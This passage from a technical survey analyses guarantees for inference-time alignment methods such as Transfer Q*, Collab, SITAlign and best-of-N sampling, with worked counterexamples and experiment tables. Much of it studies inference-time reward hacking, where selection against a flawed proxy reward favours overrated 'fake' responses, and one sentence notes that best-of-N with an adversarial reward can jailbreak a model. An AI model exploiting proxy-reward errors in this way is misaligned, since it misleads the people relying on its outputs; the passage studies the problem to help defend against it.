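Subtracting this gain from the baseline's gap gives the theorem. The argument for the gain requires exact values of Q_B, but it works for any baseline, even one that is badly aligned or not aligned at all.

### A baseline that is not optimal

Suppose the baseline's score on the regularised objective is δ below the maximum. The inequality for the baseline's gap then holds with δ added to the right-hand side:

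J(π*) − J(π_B) ≤ β · KL(π* ‖ π_ref) + δ

δ equals β times the baseline's KL divergence from the optimal policy, so it can be large. If the baseline differs from that policy by 0.05 nats per token, which would be hard to notice in any one sentence, the divergence over 200 tokens is 10 nats. At β = 0.1, δ is then 1, which is as large as the whole range of a reward between 0 and 1.

Now suppose the baseline is exactly optimal, but for the proxy r̂. The same argument limits its gap in expected proxy reward, Ĵ(π*) − Ĵ(π_B). Returning to the true reward brings back the underrating and overrating terms from the three-way split of the gap:

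J(π*) − J(π_B) ≤ β · KL(π* ‖ π_ref) + E_π*[r* − r̂] + E_{π_B}[r̂ − r*]

If r̂ is never off by more than 0.1, the two new terms add at most 0.2. If only its average error on the reference model's responses is small, the two terms depend on coverage and can be much larger.

The guarantee also depends on which reward scores the completions. When r̂ is used both to train the baseline and to steer it, the gain from steering is measured in r̂, so the final bound must account for how much r̂ overrates the steered model's responses instead of the baseline's.

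| Baseline | Reward that scores completions | Added to the bound |
|---|---|---|
| Exact optimum for r* | r* | Nothing |
| δ below the optimum for r* | r* | δ |
| Exact optimum for r̂ | r* | Comparator's underrating, baseline's overrating |
| Exact optimum for r̂ | r̂ | Comparator's underrating, steered model's overrating |
| δ below the optimum for r̂ | r̂ | δ, comparator's underrating, steered model's overrating |

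The last row describes most real uses. The third row could apply when a program can check the finished response, as unit tests do for code, but the baseline learned from human preferences.

The split between δ and reward error depends partly on which reward the baseline is said to optimize. Any policy π_B that gives some probability to everything the reference model might write is exactly optimal for the reward β · log(π_B/π_ref), an identity DPO relies on. A developer can therefore set δ to zero by declaring this to be the baseline's reward, but its difference from r* then enters the bound as underrating and overrating. The assumption constrains the baseline only because the theorem fixes the reward in advance.

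### How large the bound is

Suppose a prompt has a single best response, 200 tokens long, and the reference model gives each token a fairly high probability of about 0.61, which is a surprisal of 0.5 nats. The comparator always gives this response, so KL(π* ‖ π_ref) is 200 × 0.5 = 100. With β = 0.1, the first term of the bound is 10, while the reward scale runs only from 0 to 1.

The proof shows that the second term, α · h, is no larger than the steering gain, which cannot exceed 1. The whole bound is therefore at least 9 and does not rule out any outcome.

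A smaller β does reduce the first term, and Chakraborty and colleagues list a small β as one of two cases in which the guarantee is strong. (The other is a reference model already close to the comparator.) But β describes how somebody trained the baseline. Changing it means assuming a different baseline. Suppose that every response but the best one has a reward of 0:

| β | First term of the bound | How often the baseline gives the best response |
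|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 | Less than once in 10³⁹ responses |
| 0.01 | 1 | Half the time |
| 0.001 | 0.1 | Practically always |

The bound is useful only when the baseline already solves the problem by itself. This holds beyond the example because the first term limits the baseline's own gap, before any steering. A developer whose baseline had a gap of at most 0.1 would already have most of what the theorem guarantees.

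Replacing π* with a less demanding comparator gives a more informative bound. The argument about the baseline's gap works for any policy, including the reference model restricted to responses whose reward is within 0.05 of the best. If these responses make up a share p of the reference model's output, the restricted policy's KL divergence from the reference model is log(1/p), and the baseline's gap to the best response is at most 0.05 + β · log(1/p). For p = 1% and β = 0.1, this bound is 0.51. The guarantee is still weak, but it no longer grows with the length of one particular response. It still requires the baseline to be exactly optimal.

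### The improvement over the baseline

With exact values of Q_B, Transfer Q* earns at least as much expected reward as its baseline plus α · h. This bound holds for any baseline and for whatever reward the developer supplies, so it does not need the optimality assumption. It also applies to controlled decoding, with the reference model as the baseline.

If the supplied reward is a proxy r̂, however, only the expected proxy reward is certain to rise. Suppose the baseline gives responses A and B equally often. A has a proxy reward and a true reward of 0.5, while B has a proxy reward of 1 and a true reward of 0. Steering with α = 0.1 raises the probability of B to 99.3%. The expected proxy reward rises from 0.75 to nearly 1, and the expected true reward falls from 0.25 to 0.003.

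The improvement also applies only to plain reward, without the KL penalty. If the baseline were the optimum of the regularised objective, any move away from it would lower that objective, and steering would lower it by exactly β · h. A developer who wants the best regularised policy and already has the baseline that the theorem assumes therefore has no reason to steer it.

The same inequality improves another part of the theorem, which limits how far steering can take the model from the reference model. For rewards between 0 and r_max and responses of T tokens, the paper proves

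KL(π_T ‖ π_ref) ≤ (1/β + T/α) · r_max

With β = 0.1, α = 1, T = 200 and r_max = 1, the limit is 210 nats. But α · h cannot exceed r_max, so h is at most r_max/α, however long the response is. Using this bound in the proof removes the factor T and reduces the limit to 11 nats. The sharper limit still depends on the assumption that the baseline is optimal, which is the source of the 1/β term.

The bound is a poor guide to choosing α. Chakraborty and colleagues suggest tuning α to minimise α · h. This is apparently a sign error, since a larger α · h makes the bound smaller. But maximising α · h is not right either. Suppose the baseline gives one-token replies, 10% of which are good, and the reward is 1 for a good reply and 0 otherwise. α · h peaks at 0.40 when α is about 0.23, and the steered model then gives a good reply 90% of the time. At α = 0.1, it gives a good reply 99.96% of the time,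 although α · h has fallen to 0.23.

### One completion per candidate

The theorem uses the exact average Q_B, but the algorithm scores a single completion of each candidate. Chakraborty and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis assumes unlimited samples, and they call the extension to finite samples standard.

If half of a token's completions earn 1 and half earn 0, the token's value is 0.5, and an estimate from one completion is always off by 0.5. Reducing the typical error to 0.05 requires averaging 100 completions. With ten candidates at each of 200 positions, that would raise the number of completions generated for one response from 2,000 to 200,000.

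Noise also invalidates the argument for the steering gain, because a single lucky completion can make a poor token look excellent. Suppose nine of ten equally likely candidate tokens lead to a reward of 1 in 30% of completions and 0 in the rest, while the tenth always leads to 0.5. With exact values and α = 0.1, the tenth gets a probability of 45%. If each value is instead estimated from one completion, there is a 96% chance that at least one of the other nine scores 1, and the tenth gets only about 4% on average. If the baseline finished the response from there, the expected reward would be 0.39 with exact values, 0.32 with no steering and 0.31 with single completions. Steering at later tokens may well make up the loss, but the proof no longer guarantees that it will.

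A later version of the algorithm takes the candidate token with the highest score, Q_B/α + log π_B, instead of sampling in proportion to the weights. Even with exact values, this version can do worse than the baseline. If the baseline gives a dull reply with probability 0.9 and reward 0, and a good one with probability 0.1 and reward 1, then at α = 1 the dull reply has the higher score and is always chosen, so expected reward falls from 0.1 to 0.

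### The experiments

Chakraborty and colleagues tested direct transfer in six set-ups, each with a DPO model as the baseline and a separate reward model as the target. The prompts came from UltraFeedback, the HH dialogues and Berkeley Nectar. In all six, Transfer Q* earned a higher average reward than the DPO baseline, ARGS and an approximate version of controlled decoding. The largest improvement over controlled decoding was 1.45 times, according to the paper's introduction.

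The set-ups do not satisfy the theorem's main assumption. Three of them use the same baseline, Zephyr-7B-α, with three different reward models. One policy cannot be exactly optimal for all three unless the rewards agree up to scale and a constant for each prompt. One of these reward models, Gemma-7B, is also the target in an indirect-transfer experiment with the same dataset and starting model, where the paper treats it as different from the baseline's reward.

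Some evidence suggests that such a mismatch matters. In synthetic tests, the researchers set some of a reward model's final weights to zero, so that no available baseline had been trained on the new reward. Transfer Q* then did worse without its correction for indirect transfer than with it.

Average reward is a fair test of the steering gain, since the proof concerns the reward used for steering. It cannot show whether true reward rose, because exploiting errors in the steering reward also raises the average. The published averages are scaled so that the reference model scores 0 and Transfer Q* scores 1, which makes the methods easy to rank but leaves out the size of the gains in the reward's own units.

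As a separate check, GPT-4 rated pairs of responses to 300 prompts for relevance, accuracy and insightfulness. The figures are the percentage of comparisons that Transfer Q* won or tied.

| Compared with | UltraFeedback | HH | Nectar |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARGS on the reference model | 86.7 | 72.0 | 75.3 |
| ARGS on the DPO baseline | 68.0 | 71.3 | 74.0 |
| DPO baseline alone | 70.7 | 77.3 | 70.0 |
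| Approximate controlled decoding | 66.7 | 65.3 | 67.3 |

Only the comparison with the DPO baseline is relevant to the part of the theorem that still holds, and it favours steering in all three cases. The lead over controlled decoding is harder to judge because the researchers didn't have the original code and used a version with no trained prefix scorer, which is not the method Mudgal and colleagues tested. Counting ties as successes also raises both sides' scores. If a third of the comparisons were ties, two equally good methods would each score 67%.

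The sample responses show why a judge other than the reward model is useful. One prompt asks for the next number in the sequence 2, 6, 14, 30, 62. Each number is twice the previous one plus 2, so the answer is 126. Transfer Q* responded with a confident explanation that each term is three times the previous one. (The other two methods shown also got the pattern wrong.)

### Several baselines at once

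If no available model matches the target reward, a developer could try to combine several. *Collab* (Chakraborty, Bhatt and colleagues, 2025) does this by switching between models while generating a response. At every position, each model π_j proposes ten tokens. For each token, the method estimates the target reward that π_j would earn if it completed the response from there, then subtracts α times the KL divergence between π_j and the reference model at that position. It picks the token with the highest result.

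Each model has its own reward r_j, which the paper describes as "latent and unobservable". The bound on the gap is

min over j of [δ_j + α · KL(π_j ‖ π_ref at the next token)] + β · KL(π* ‖ π_ref)

where δ_j is the largest difference between the target reward and r_j on any completion. (It is unrelated to the optimisation error δ above.) The last term is the same as in Transfer Q*, and so is its source: a lemma that takes every model to be the exact optimum for its own reward. In the 200-token example, that term alone is again 10.

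Collab therefore assumes that each of several models is exactly optimal for its own unknown reward, instead of assuming that somebody has aligned a model to the target reward. Nobody can calculate δ_j, because r_j is unobservable. The lemma also assumes that all the models share the same reference model and β. Two of the seven experimental set-ups pair Zephyr-7B-α with Starling-7B-α, but the Transfer Q* paper lists Mistral-7B as the starting model for Zephyr and OpenChat 3.5 for Starling.

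The proof also drops an error term. It first compares the ideal policy, judged by the target reward, with π_j, judged by r_j, which adds an error of δ_j. It then compares π_j, judged by r_j, with the switching policy, judged by the target reward, which adds another δ_j. The final line keeps only one of them. Both are needed, because r_j may score the best response δ_j too low and the model's top response δ_j too high, leaving the model 2δ_j short of the best response under the target reward.

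The other problem is that the proof uses, "from the definition", the inequality that the switching policy does at least as well as every single model. This needs an argument, because the method chooses each token as if one model would write everything after it. Without the KL penalty, the inequality holds if the values are exact and every token is a candidate. Choosing the best token and model at each step then never lowers the best value available, so the finished response is at least as good on average as the best single model's. With the penalty, the method may give up some reward at each position to use a model closer to the reference. Those losses can accumulate over a response, but the stated bound accounts for only one position.

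As with Transfer Q*, the remaining guarantee is an improvement over the available models, regardless of how they were trained. It requires exact completion values and a target reward that the developer can evaluate.

In GPT-4's ratings, again on 300 prompts, Collab won or tied 55% to 72% of comparisons with its individual models, which used earlier decoding methods. Against the best of several ordinary samples from the same models, it won or tied 50% to 74%. At 50%, the simpler method won the other half outright, so if any of Collab's half were ties, the simpler method won more often.

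### Thresholds on other rewards

*Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (2025) applies the same approach to several goals. Its method, SITAlign, maximises a primary reward such as helpfulness while keeping others, such as harmlessness, above a threshold. It combines the rewards into a weighted sum, using Lagrange multipliers λ_i as the weights on the constrained rewards. The values come from Transfer Q*, and the algorithm favours tokens with a high weighted total.

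The paper measures suboptimality by the Lagrangian, which combines the primary reward, the priced constraints and the KL penalty. If the ideal multipliers are known, the bound is

α · KL(π* ‖ π_ref) − β₁ · h

This is the Transfer Q* bound with the letters swapped, so α is now used for the baseline's training and β₁ for the steering. The proof refers to the original appendix and replaces the single reward with the weighted sum.

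That replacement makes the optimal-baseline assumption stronger. The original argument would need a baseline optimal for the weighted sum, while SITAlign assumes one for each reward separately. A model optimal for helpfulness alone may do badly on harmlessness. Redoing the step with such a baseline adds, for every secondary reward, λ_i times the amount by which the baseline scores below the comparator. *Bounded Rationality for LLMs* concedes that in most applications "access to such a policy is not possible" even for one reward, and its experiments use a single baseline aligned to the primary goal.

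The argument for the steering gain also needs changes. If different baselines complete the response for different rewards, the weighted sum is not the value of any one policy, and the token-by-token comparison fails. A single baseline avoids this, but the algorithm also recalculates the multipliers at every token, so the weighted sum keeps changing. With one baseline, exact values and fixed multipliers, steering is guaranteed to improve the weighted sum. Even then, helpfulness could fall or harmlessness could stay below its threshold, as long as the sum rises.

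A second theorem covers the error from approximating the multipliers, which SITAlign does with a quadratic formula to save time. The bound is

Λ · (β₁ · L_log · L_Z + β_max)

where Λ is the largest possible size of the vector of multipliers, L_log and L_Z limit how fast the normaliser and its logarithm can change, and β_max is the largest threshold. The proof replaces the actual error in the multipliers with Λ, so the bound stays the same however good the approximation is. In the harmlessness experiment the threshold is −12, and its magnitude is what counts in the proof. Since the primary reward has a fixed multiplier of 1, Λ is at least 1, and the bound is at least 12 even when the multipliers are exactly right and the true error is zero.

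The threshold comes from a test in which GPT-4 judged over 90% of responses scoring −12 or more to be harmless. But SITAlign's constraint applies to the average score, so equal numbers of responses at 0 and −24 would also satisfy it. The experiments used a threshold at which responses won or tied half of their comparisons with the baseline on harmlessness. With that threshold, SITAlign won or tied on helpfulness 22.3% more often than MOD, a method that maximises a weighted combination of rewards. MOD did better on harmlessness.

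## Best-of-N sampling with perfect and imperfect reward models

Best-of-N sampling draws N complete responses from the reference model, scores each with the reward model r̂, and returns the highest-scoring one. Unlike the methods in the last two sections, it does not steer the model during generation. It needs no training or value function, and its only setting is N. Theorists have found it almost optimal, suboptimal and optimal, but these results are compatible because they rest on different assumptions about r̂ and different measures of success.

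### Distance from the reference model

Let F(y) be the probability that a response from the reference model scores no higher than y. Best-of-N returns something that scores no higher than y only if all N candidates do, which has probability F(y)^N. If no two responses share a score, this gives the whole distribution, as Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, show:

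π_N(y | x) = F(y)^N − F⁻(y)^N

Here F⁻(y) is the probability of scoring strictly lower than y.

Many papers give the KL divergence of the best-of-N policy from the reference model as log N − (N − 1)/N, which is 3.6 nats at N = 100. The formula comes from treating each response as very rare. The percentile u of the chosen response then has density N · u^(N−1), and averaging the logarithm of that density gives the formula.

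Beirami and colleagues prove that the formula is only an upper bound on the KL divergence. If the reference model has two possible responses with probability ½ each, best-of-N can at most double the probability of the better one, so the KL divergence never exceeds log 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit as N increases. The error is at most 2N(N − 1) times the probability of the most likely response, so the formula is accurate for long, varied answers and moderate N. For a prompt like "What is the capital of France?", it is already loose at N = 20.

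This bound holds for any function that ranks the responses, however badly, so it doesn't depend on the true reward. For any such function, best-of-N also multiplies the probability of any kind of response by at most N. If the reference model gives dangerous instructions once in 10,000 responses, best-of-100 gives them at most about once in 100, even if r̂ scores them highest. These guarantees limit how far the policy drifts from the reference model, but they don't show that its responses improve.

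### Almost optimal by its own scores

Beirami and colleagues measure quality by the win rate, which is the probability that a response from the policy has a higher reward than one from the reference model, with a tie counted as half a win. The win rate of best-of-N is at most N/(N + 1), because the comparison involves N + 1 responses from the same model, and the single response on the reference side is the best of them with probability 1/(N + 1).

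Best-of-4 can thus win 80% of the time with a KL divergence of at most 0.636 nats. When each response has a low probability, the best policy for a given KL divergence reweights the percentiles exponentially and needs 0.617 nats for the same win rate. "Almost optimal" refers to this small difference. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) cites a related proof that best-of-N is asymptotically equivalent to reinforcement learning with a KL constraint.

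The theorem uses the same reward to pick the response and to decide which response wins. Of the three parts of the gap, it covers only the optimisation shortfall, not underrating or overrating. Beirami and colleagues point out that best-of-N with an adversarial reward is an effective way to jailbreak a model, and the theorem applies equally well to that use. If r* decides the winner instead, the win rate still cannot exceed N/(N + 1), but it can fall below 50%.

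Near-optimality here also refers to reward per nat of KL divergence, not per response generated. Beirami and colleagues compare best-of-N with rewind-and-repeat, which keeps drawing responses until one scores above a threshold. If a share w of responses passes, rewind-and-repeat takes 1/w draws on average, wins with probability 1 − w/2 and has a KL divergence of log(1/w). With an average of five draws, it wins 90% of the time at 1.61 nats. Best-of-5 wins 83% of the time at 0.81 nats, and best-of-9 reaches 90% at 1.31 nats. Best-of-N is therefore the better choice for somebody worried about drift, but somebody who wants to limit the number of draws might prefer rewind-and-repeat.

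### When the scores contain errors

In their best-of-N paper, Huang and colleagues let r̂ differ from r* and measure success by expected true reward. Their bound uses two quantities from the first section: ε, the root-mean-square error of r̂ on reference responses, and the comparator's coverage coefficient C. If rewards run from 0 to R_max, then

J(π*) − J(π_N) ≲ R_max · C · log(R_max/ε)/N + √N · ε

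The symbol ≲ hides a constant factor, and N must be at least a constant times C · log(R_max/ε).

The first term is the loss from drawing too few candidates. A rejection sampler with access to the comparator π* would go through the N candidates and accept each with probability proportional to π*/π_ref. With enough candidates, the accepted response would follow nearly the same distribution as the comparator's responses. Best-of-N picks the candidate with the highest r̂ from the same N, so its response scores at least as high on r̂ as the accepted one. It can therefore fall short of the comparator on r̂ only because N may be too small.

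The second term is the overrating. Best-of-N never multiplies a response's probability by more than N, so its own coverage coefficient is at most N. The Cauchy-Schwarz inequality from the first section then limits the overrating to √N · ε.

Take rewards from 0 to 1, C = 100 and ε = 0.01. With the hidden constants set to 1, the bound is 460/N + 0.01 · √N:

| N | Too little search | Overrating | Total |
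|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.92 | 0.22 | 1.14 |
| 1,000 | 0.46 | 0.32 | 0.78 |
| 2,040 | 0.23 | 0.45 | 0.68 |
| 5,000 | 0.09 | 0.71 | 0.80 |
| 10,000 | 0.05 | 1.00 | 1.05 |

The bound is vacuous when N is very small or very large, and not very informative in between. Huang and colleagues choose the N that makes the two terms equal, about 1,285 here, which gives a bound of 0.72. Ignoring a logarithmic factor, the bound at the best N is proportional to ε^(2/3), so reducing the reward model's error by a factor of eight reduces the bound only by a factor of four. The same reduction in error would lower the limit for all methods, a quarter of √C · ε, by a factor of eight.

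Huang and colleagues prove that this weakness comes from the algorithm and not just from their analysis. For any large enough N, they construct a case with good coverage in which best-of-N loses about √N · ε. They also show that no choice of N can guarantee a loss smaller than about ε^(2/3).

More search can lower the expected true reward. In a simple example, half of the reference model's responses are good, with a true reward of 0.9, and almost all the others are bad, with a true reward of 0. The reward model scores all of these correctly. The remaining one response in 10,000 is a fake, with a true reward of 0 but a score of 1, which makes ε only 0.01. The expected true reward is 0.898 for best-of-10 and 0.891 for best-of-100. It falls to 0.33 for best-of-10,000, which returns a fake 63% of the time. At N = 100,000, best-of-N returns a fake almost every time.

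Best-of-N has a better guarantee when the comparator's density ratio π*/π_ref has a modest maximum, C_∞, as well as a modest average. The search term then becomes R_max · exp(−N/C_∞), which shrinks much faster as N grows. If a task is pass or fail and 1% of the reference model's responses pass, C and C_∞ are both 100 for the comparator that gives only passing responses. With ε = 0.01 again, 460 candidates give a bound of 0.22 instead of 0.68. For graded quality, C_∞ can be exponentially larger than C, in which case this improvement disappears.

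### Penalising rare responses

The trouble with N is that it does two jobs. A large N finds good responses, while a small N is the only protection against errors in r̂. Huang and colleagues separate the two in an algorithm called InferenceTimePessimism. It aims for the policy that maximises the expected proxy reward minus β times the chi-squared divergence from the reference model, which they define as (C_π − 1)/2, where C_π is the policy's own coverage coefficient. The solution is

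π(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · max(0, (r̂(x, y) − λ)/β)

where λ makes the probabilities add up to 1. The algorithm estimates λ from N samples. It then goes through candidates in turn and accepts each with a probability proportional to its weight. If it accepts none, it returns one further sample.

The chi-squared penalty makes the weight grow linearly with the score, whereas a KL penalty makes it grow exponentially. In the example with the fakes, β = 0.1 gives fakes a total probability of 0.03% under the chi-squared penalty and 0.05% under the KL penalty. At β = 0.01, these probabilities rise to 0.12% and 82%. Rejection sampling also needs fewer draws for linear weights, roughly 1/β (for rewards up to 1, and ignoring logarithms), while exponential weights can need exp(1/β).

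For any β and a large enough N, the loss is bounded by

√C · ε + β · C + ε²/β

again up to a constant. Setting β = ε/√C makes all three terms equal to √C · ε, which matches the lower limit for every method up to a constant. This is the sense in which the algorithm is optimal. With C = 100 and ε = 0.01, the right β is 0.001 and the bound is 0.3, less than half of what best-of-N could guarantee. The price is about 11,500 samples instead of 2,040, with all constants set to 1. Some extra cost is unavoidable, since Huang and colleagues prove that any method with the optimal guarantee needs at least about 1/ε samples in the worst case.

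Once β is fixed, drawing more samples never makes the bound worse. Performance can still fall as N grows if it started better than the bound, as Huang and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote. But β must now be chosen carefully, as N had to be before. In the same example, a β ten times too large or too small gives a bound of 1.11, which is vacuous.

The experiments used school mathematics (GSM8K), harder mathematics (MATH) and exam questions from two MMLU subjects. A program can check the answers to all of these, so the true reward was available for evaluation. The table gives the percentage improvement in accuracy over the reference model, Phi-3-Mini, with InferenceTimePessimism first and best-of-N second. The columns are four reward models in order of size.

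| Task | OASST (1.4B) | Gemma (2B) | Llama (3B) | Armo (7B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.9 / −5.6 | 5.6 / 4.1 | 12.0 / 12.1 | 12.4 / 13.1 |
| MMLU | −0.7 / −5.6 | 14.3 / 7.6 | 24.5 / 25.4 | 21.1 / 16.2 |
| MATH | 3.4 / 3.3 | 18.4 / 15.4 | 41.5 / 41.7 | 26.7 / 21.7 |

The pessimistic method did better than best-of-N in eight of the twelve comparisons. The clearest case was GSM8K with the smallest reward model, where best-of-N did worse than no selection. Most of the other differences are within the margins of error, which are about one point on GSM8K and four to six on the other tasks. The comparison also favours the pessimistic method, because it used the best β for each case while best-of-N used N = 8,192 throughout. Huang and colleagues suspect that the differences are small because the tasks are pass or fail, and their theory predicts that a well-chosen N is nearly optimal for such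 tasks.

### Choosing less greedily

A milder change is soft best-of-N, which picks one of the N candidates with probability proportional to exp(r̂/β) instead of always taking the top one. It becomes ordinary best-of-N as β approaches 0 and a random choice as β grows. With very many candidates, it converges to the KL-regularised policy for r̂, so in the example it is safe at β = 0.1 but returns fakes 82% of the time at β = 0.01.

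Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2026), in *Best-of-N Through the Smoothing Lens*, bound its loss in expected true reward. They first convert both rewards to percentiles among the reference model's responses. This is sensible, since best-of-N uses only the ranking, and a proxy that ranks everything correctly then has no error. As N grows, their bound approaches

√e_β · (1/√p̂ + 1/√p*) + β · log(1/p*)

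Here p̂ and p* are the reference model's probabilities of giving a top response according to r̂ and r*. The error e_β is β · log E_ref[exp((r* − r̂)²/β)], an average of the squared error that gives more weight to large errors as β shrinks. For ordinary best-of-N, e_β becomes the largest squared error on any response, and the last term disappears.

Unlike the bound by Huang and colleagues, this one does not grow indefinitely with N, but it depends on the probability p* of the best response, which is tiny for long responses. For the 200-token response in the section on Transfer Q*, p* is e^(−100), so 1/√p* is about 5 × 10²¹, and the bound is informative only if the reward error is practically zero. The conversion to percentiles makes this worse. If percentiles were spread perfectly evenly, as the paper assumes, the top score would have probability zero and the bound would be infinite, though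 a model with finitely many responses only approximates that assumption.

Aminian and colleagues derive a condition under which soft best-of-N has a smaller upper bound than best-of-N. A smaller upper bound doesn't prove a smaller loss, though, and their lower bound for best-of-N is negative whenever N times the largest error exceeds 1, so it cannot show that best-of-N does badly in that case. The evidence for softening therefore comes more from experiments. With a 1-billion-parameter model and prompts designed to elicit harmful answers, the answers chosen by best-of-N with a weak reward model became less harmless at large N, and softer selection reduced this decline. With a strong reward model, the harmlessness score rose much further. Another language model judged harmlessness in place of r*, so these results also depend on a proxy.

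### Rising and then falling

In the example with the fakes, true reward rises with N, peaks and then falls. In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025) try to prove that this pattern is typical. Their theorem covers methods with one setting that shifts probability smoothly towards higher proxy scores, including best-of-N. It states that expected true reward either moves in one direction throughout or changes direction exactly once. Expected true reward can therefore rise steadily, fall steadily, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. The theorem is called "Inevitability of Reward Hacking", but only one of these four cases matches the pattern in the example.

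The theorem is also too strong as stated, because it allows any bounded true reward. Suppose the true reward is 1 for responses between the 50th and 90th percentiles of the proxy score and for the top 0.1%, and 0 for everything else. The expected true reward of best-of-N is then

0.9^N − 0.5^N + 1 − 0.999^N

This rises from 0.40 at N = 1 to 0.61 at N = 3, falls to 0.05 near N = 45, then climbs to 0.99 at N = 5,000.

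For best-of-N, the expected true reward has a single peak as N grows if the average true reward r* rises with the proxy percentile up to some point and falls beyond it. Raising N shifts weight from the rising part to the falling part, so once the expected true reward starts to fall, it cannot rise again. This condition is plausible for a reward model that is right about ordinary responses and wrong about extreme ones, but it is an additional assumption about r*.

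Khalaf and colleagues propose a remedy, HedgeTune, which looks for the N at which expected true reward is highest. It takes a set of responses with both proxy and true scores, calculates how expected true reward changes with N, and solves for the point where the rate of change is zero. The same procedure finds the best β for soft best-of-N. It also works for best-of-Poisson, a variant that draws a random number of candidates and comes within 0.007 nats of the KL-optimal policy for the proxy.

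If the curve's only turning point is a peak, HedgeTune finds the right setting. In the example with two turns, HedgeTune could stop at N = 3, or even at the low point near N = 45. Plotting the whole estimated curve would avoid this with little extra computation.

HedgeTune needs true reward scores for calibration, which Khalaf and colleagues name as a main limitation. They suggest substituting scores from a language model judge or a larger reward model that would take too much compute to run on every request. The tuned setting is then the best one for the substitute's scores. In a synthetic test, they generated 60,000 responses to one prompt and defined a true reward that agreed with the proxy except among the top scores, where it fell as the proxy rose. When this reversal affected 5% of responses, tuned soft best-of-N gave about 10% more true reward than best-of-N from around N = 50 onward.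 In tests where a large reward model stood in for the true reward, tuning also prevented that reward from declining.

### Win rate and pairwise error

*Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (Sriraman and Block, 2026) questions the measures behind the unfavourable results for best-of-N. For open-ended tasks, reward models are trained only on comparisons, and evaluators usually report win rates. Squared error is also a poor measure of a reward model used for best-of-N, because doubling every score changes the error but not the response selected.

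They therefore measure success by the win rate against the reference model, as Beirami and colleagues do, but with r* deciding who wins. They measure the quality of r̂ by its pairwise error, ε_pw. This is the probability that r̂ and r* disagree about which of two random reference responses is better, with half weight when only one of them sees a tie. Coverage changes too. Their measure is

E_M = E_ref[max(0, π*/π_ref − M)]

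which is the part of the comparator's probability that lies above M times the reference model's. If the comparator gives only the best 1% of responses, in their original proportions, E_M is zero for any M of at least 100.

Writing W for the win rate under r*, they prove

W(π*) − W(π_N) ≲ N · ε_pw · log(1/ε_pw) + E_M, with M = N/log(1/ε_pw)

The proof is similar to the one for expected reward, and again one term grows with N while the other shrinks. But here, if N is chosen well, no method that uses only samples and scores can guarantee a smaller worst-case loss than best-of-N, apart from constants and a logarithm.

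This doesn't contradict Huang and colleagues, because a mistake can lower the true reward a lot while barely lowering the win rate. Suppose 1% of the reference model's responses are of type A, with a true reward of 1, and 1% are of type B, with a true reward of 0.1. The rest have a true reward of 0. The reward model scores every response correctly, except that it swaps the scores of A and B. With a large N, best-of-N almost always returns B.

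| Measure | Always A | Always B | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected true reward | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Win rate against the reference model | 99.5% | 98.5% | 1 point |

The two measures of reward error differ just as much. The root-mean-square error is 0.13, large enough to make √C · ε vacuous for a comparator that always gives A. The pairwise error is 0.0002, because the reward model is wrong only on pairs with one A and one B. Sriraman and Block explain that the worst cases in Huang and colleagues' proofs also put large reward differences on responses that are rare under the reference model, where those differences barely affect the win rate.

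Sriraman and Block call the earlier suboptimality "an artifact of the assumptions", which seems too dismissive. If response A solves the user's problem and response B is only slightly better than the usual failure, choosing B over A loses nearly all the value to the user, but the win rate does not reflect this. They also prove that a small pairwise error does not limit the loss in expected reward, at least when rewards have no upper limit. The win rate can also exaggerate a small loss. If all rewards lie between 0.50 and 0.51, choosing the worst response instead of the best lowers the reward by 0.01 and the win rate by nearly 100 points.

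The disagreement disappears for pass-or-fail tasks, because a policy's win rate is then ½ plus half its advantage in expected reward over the reference model. Both papers find that best-of-N sampling with a well-chosen N is nearly optimal in this case.

### Choosing at random from the top

Too large an N still does harm under the new measures. In the example with the fakes, the win rate falls from about 75% at N = 10 to 25% when best-of-N returns only fakes. Sriraman and Block's remedy is to penalise E_M instead of the chi-squared divergence. The optimal policy then turns out to be the reference model restricted to the top 1/M of responses by proxy score. To approximate it, the algorithm draws N responses and returns a random one from the top N/M, rounded up. Its loss in win rate is bounded by

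E_M + M · ε_pw + 1/N

up to a constant. More samples can only improve this bound. With M = 100 in the example, about 1% of the top group are fakes, and this stays true however many responses the algorithm draws.

Sriraman and Block describe the variant as provably eliminating reward hacking. This is true for N, but a poorly chosen M can still cause reward hacking. At M = 10,000, for example, the top group consists entirely of fakes. They say that M needs tuning, so they expect ordinary best-of-N to remain the usual choice.

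The restricted policy is the same one that rewind-and-repeat produces when its threshold accepts the top 1/M of responses. Beirami and colleagues rank it below best-of-N because it moves further from the reference model for the same win rate. Sriraman and Block find it optimal because they do not penalize that distance. They also prove that InferenceTimePessimism, the chi-squared method, can lose arbitrarily many times more win rate than theirs, even with the best β, although it is optimal for expected reward.

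Here again, an optimal guarantee can be weak. To compete with a comparator that gives only the best 1% of responses, M should be about 100, which makes the bound roughly 100 · ε_pw. The bound falls to 0.1 only if the reward model misranks at most one random pair in 1,000. The reward model in the controlled decoding experiments agreed with people on 71% of pairs, far below 99.9%, though some of the disagreement is noise in people's choices.

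Evaluators often measure win rates against a strong opponent model such as GPT-4 rather than the reference model. Sriraman and Block extend their theorems to this case, but the reward-error term grows by a factor of L, the largest ratio of the opponent's probability for a response to the reference model's. If the opponent gives each token of even one 200-token response 5% more probability than the reference model does, L is at least 17,000.

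### What a user must know to choose N

Every guarantee that allows for reward errors assumes that N, or the parameter that replaces it, is chosen well. The formulas for choosing it contain quantities that depend on the true reward r*.

| Method and source | Setting | What the choice depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-N, Huang and colleagues | N | Coverage C, error ε |
| Chi-squared penalty, Huang and colleagues | β | Coverage C, error ε |
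| Soft best-of-N, Aminian and colleagues | β and N | Weighted error, probability of the top responses |
| HedgeTune, Khalaf and colleagues | N or β | True scores for a sample of responses |
| Best-of-N or top 1/M, Sriraman and Block | N or M | Pairwise error ε_pw, coverage E_M |

If a program can check answers, most of this can be measured. Sampling a thousand responses to a prompt and checking them gives the share that passes, which determines C for the comparator that produces only correct answers. Comparing r̂ with the checker's results on the same responses gives ε. These measurements are useful when the checker works only during development, for instance because it relies on an answer key. If the checker can run on every request, r̂ is unnecessary, because the system can return a response that passes.

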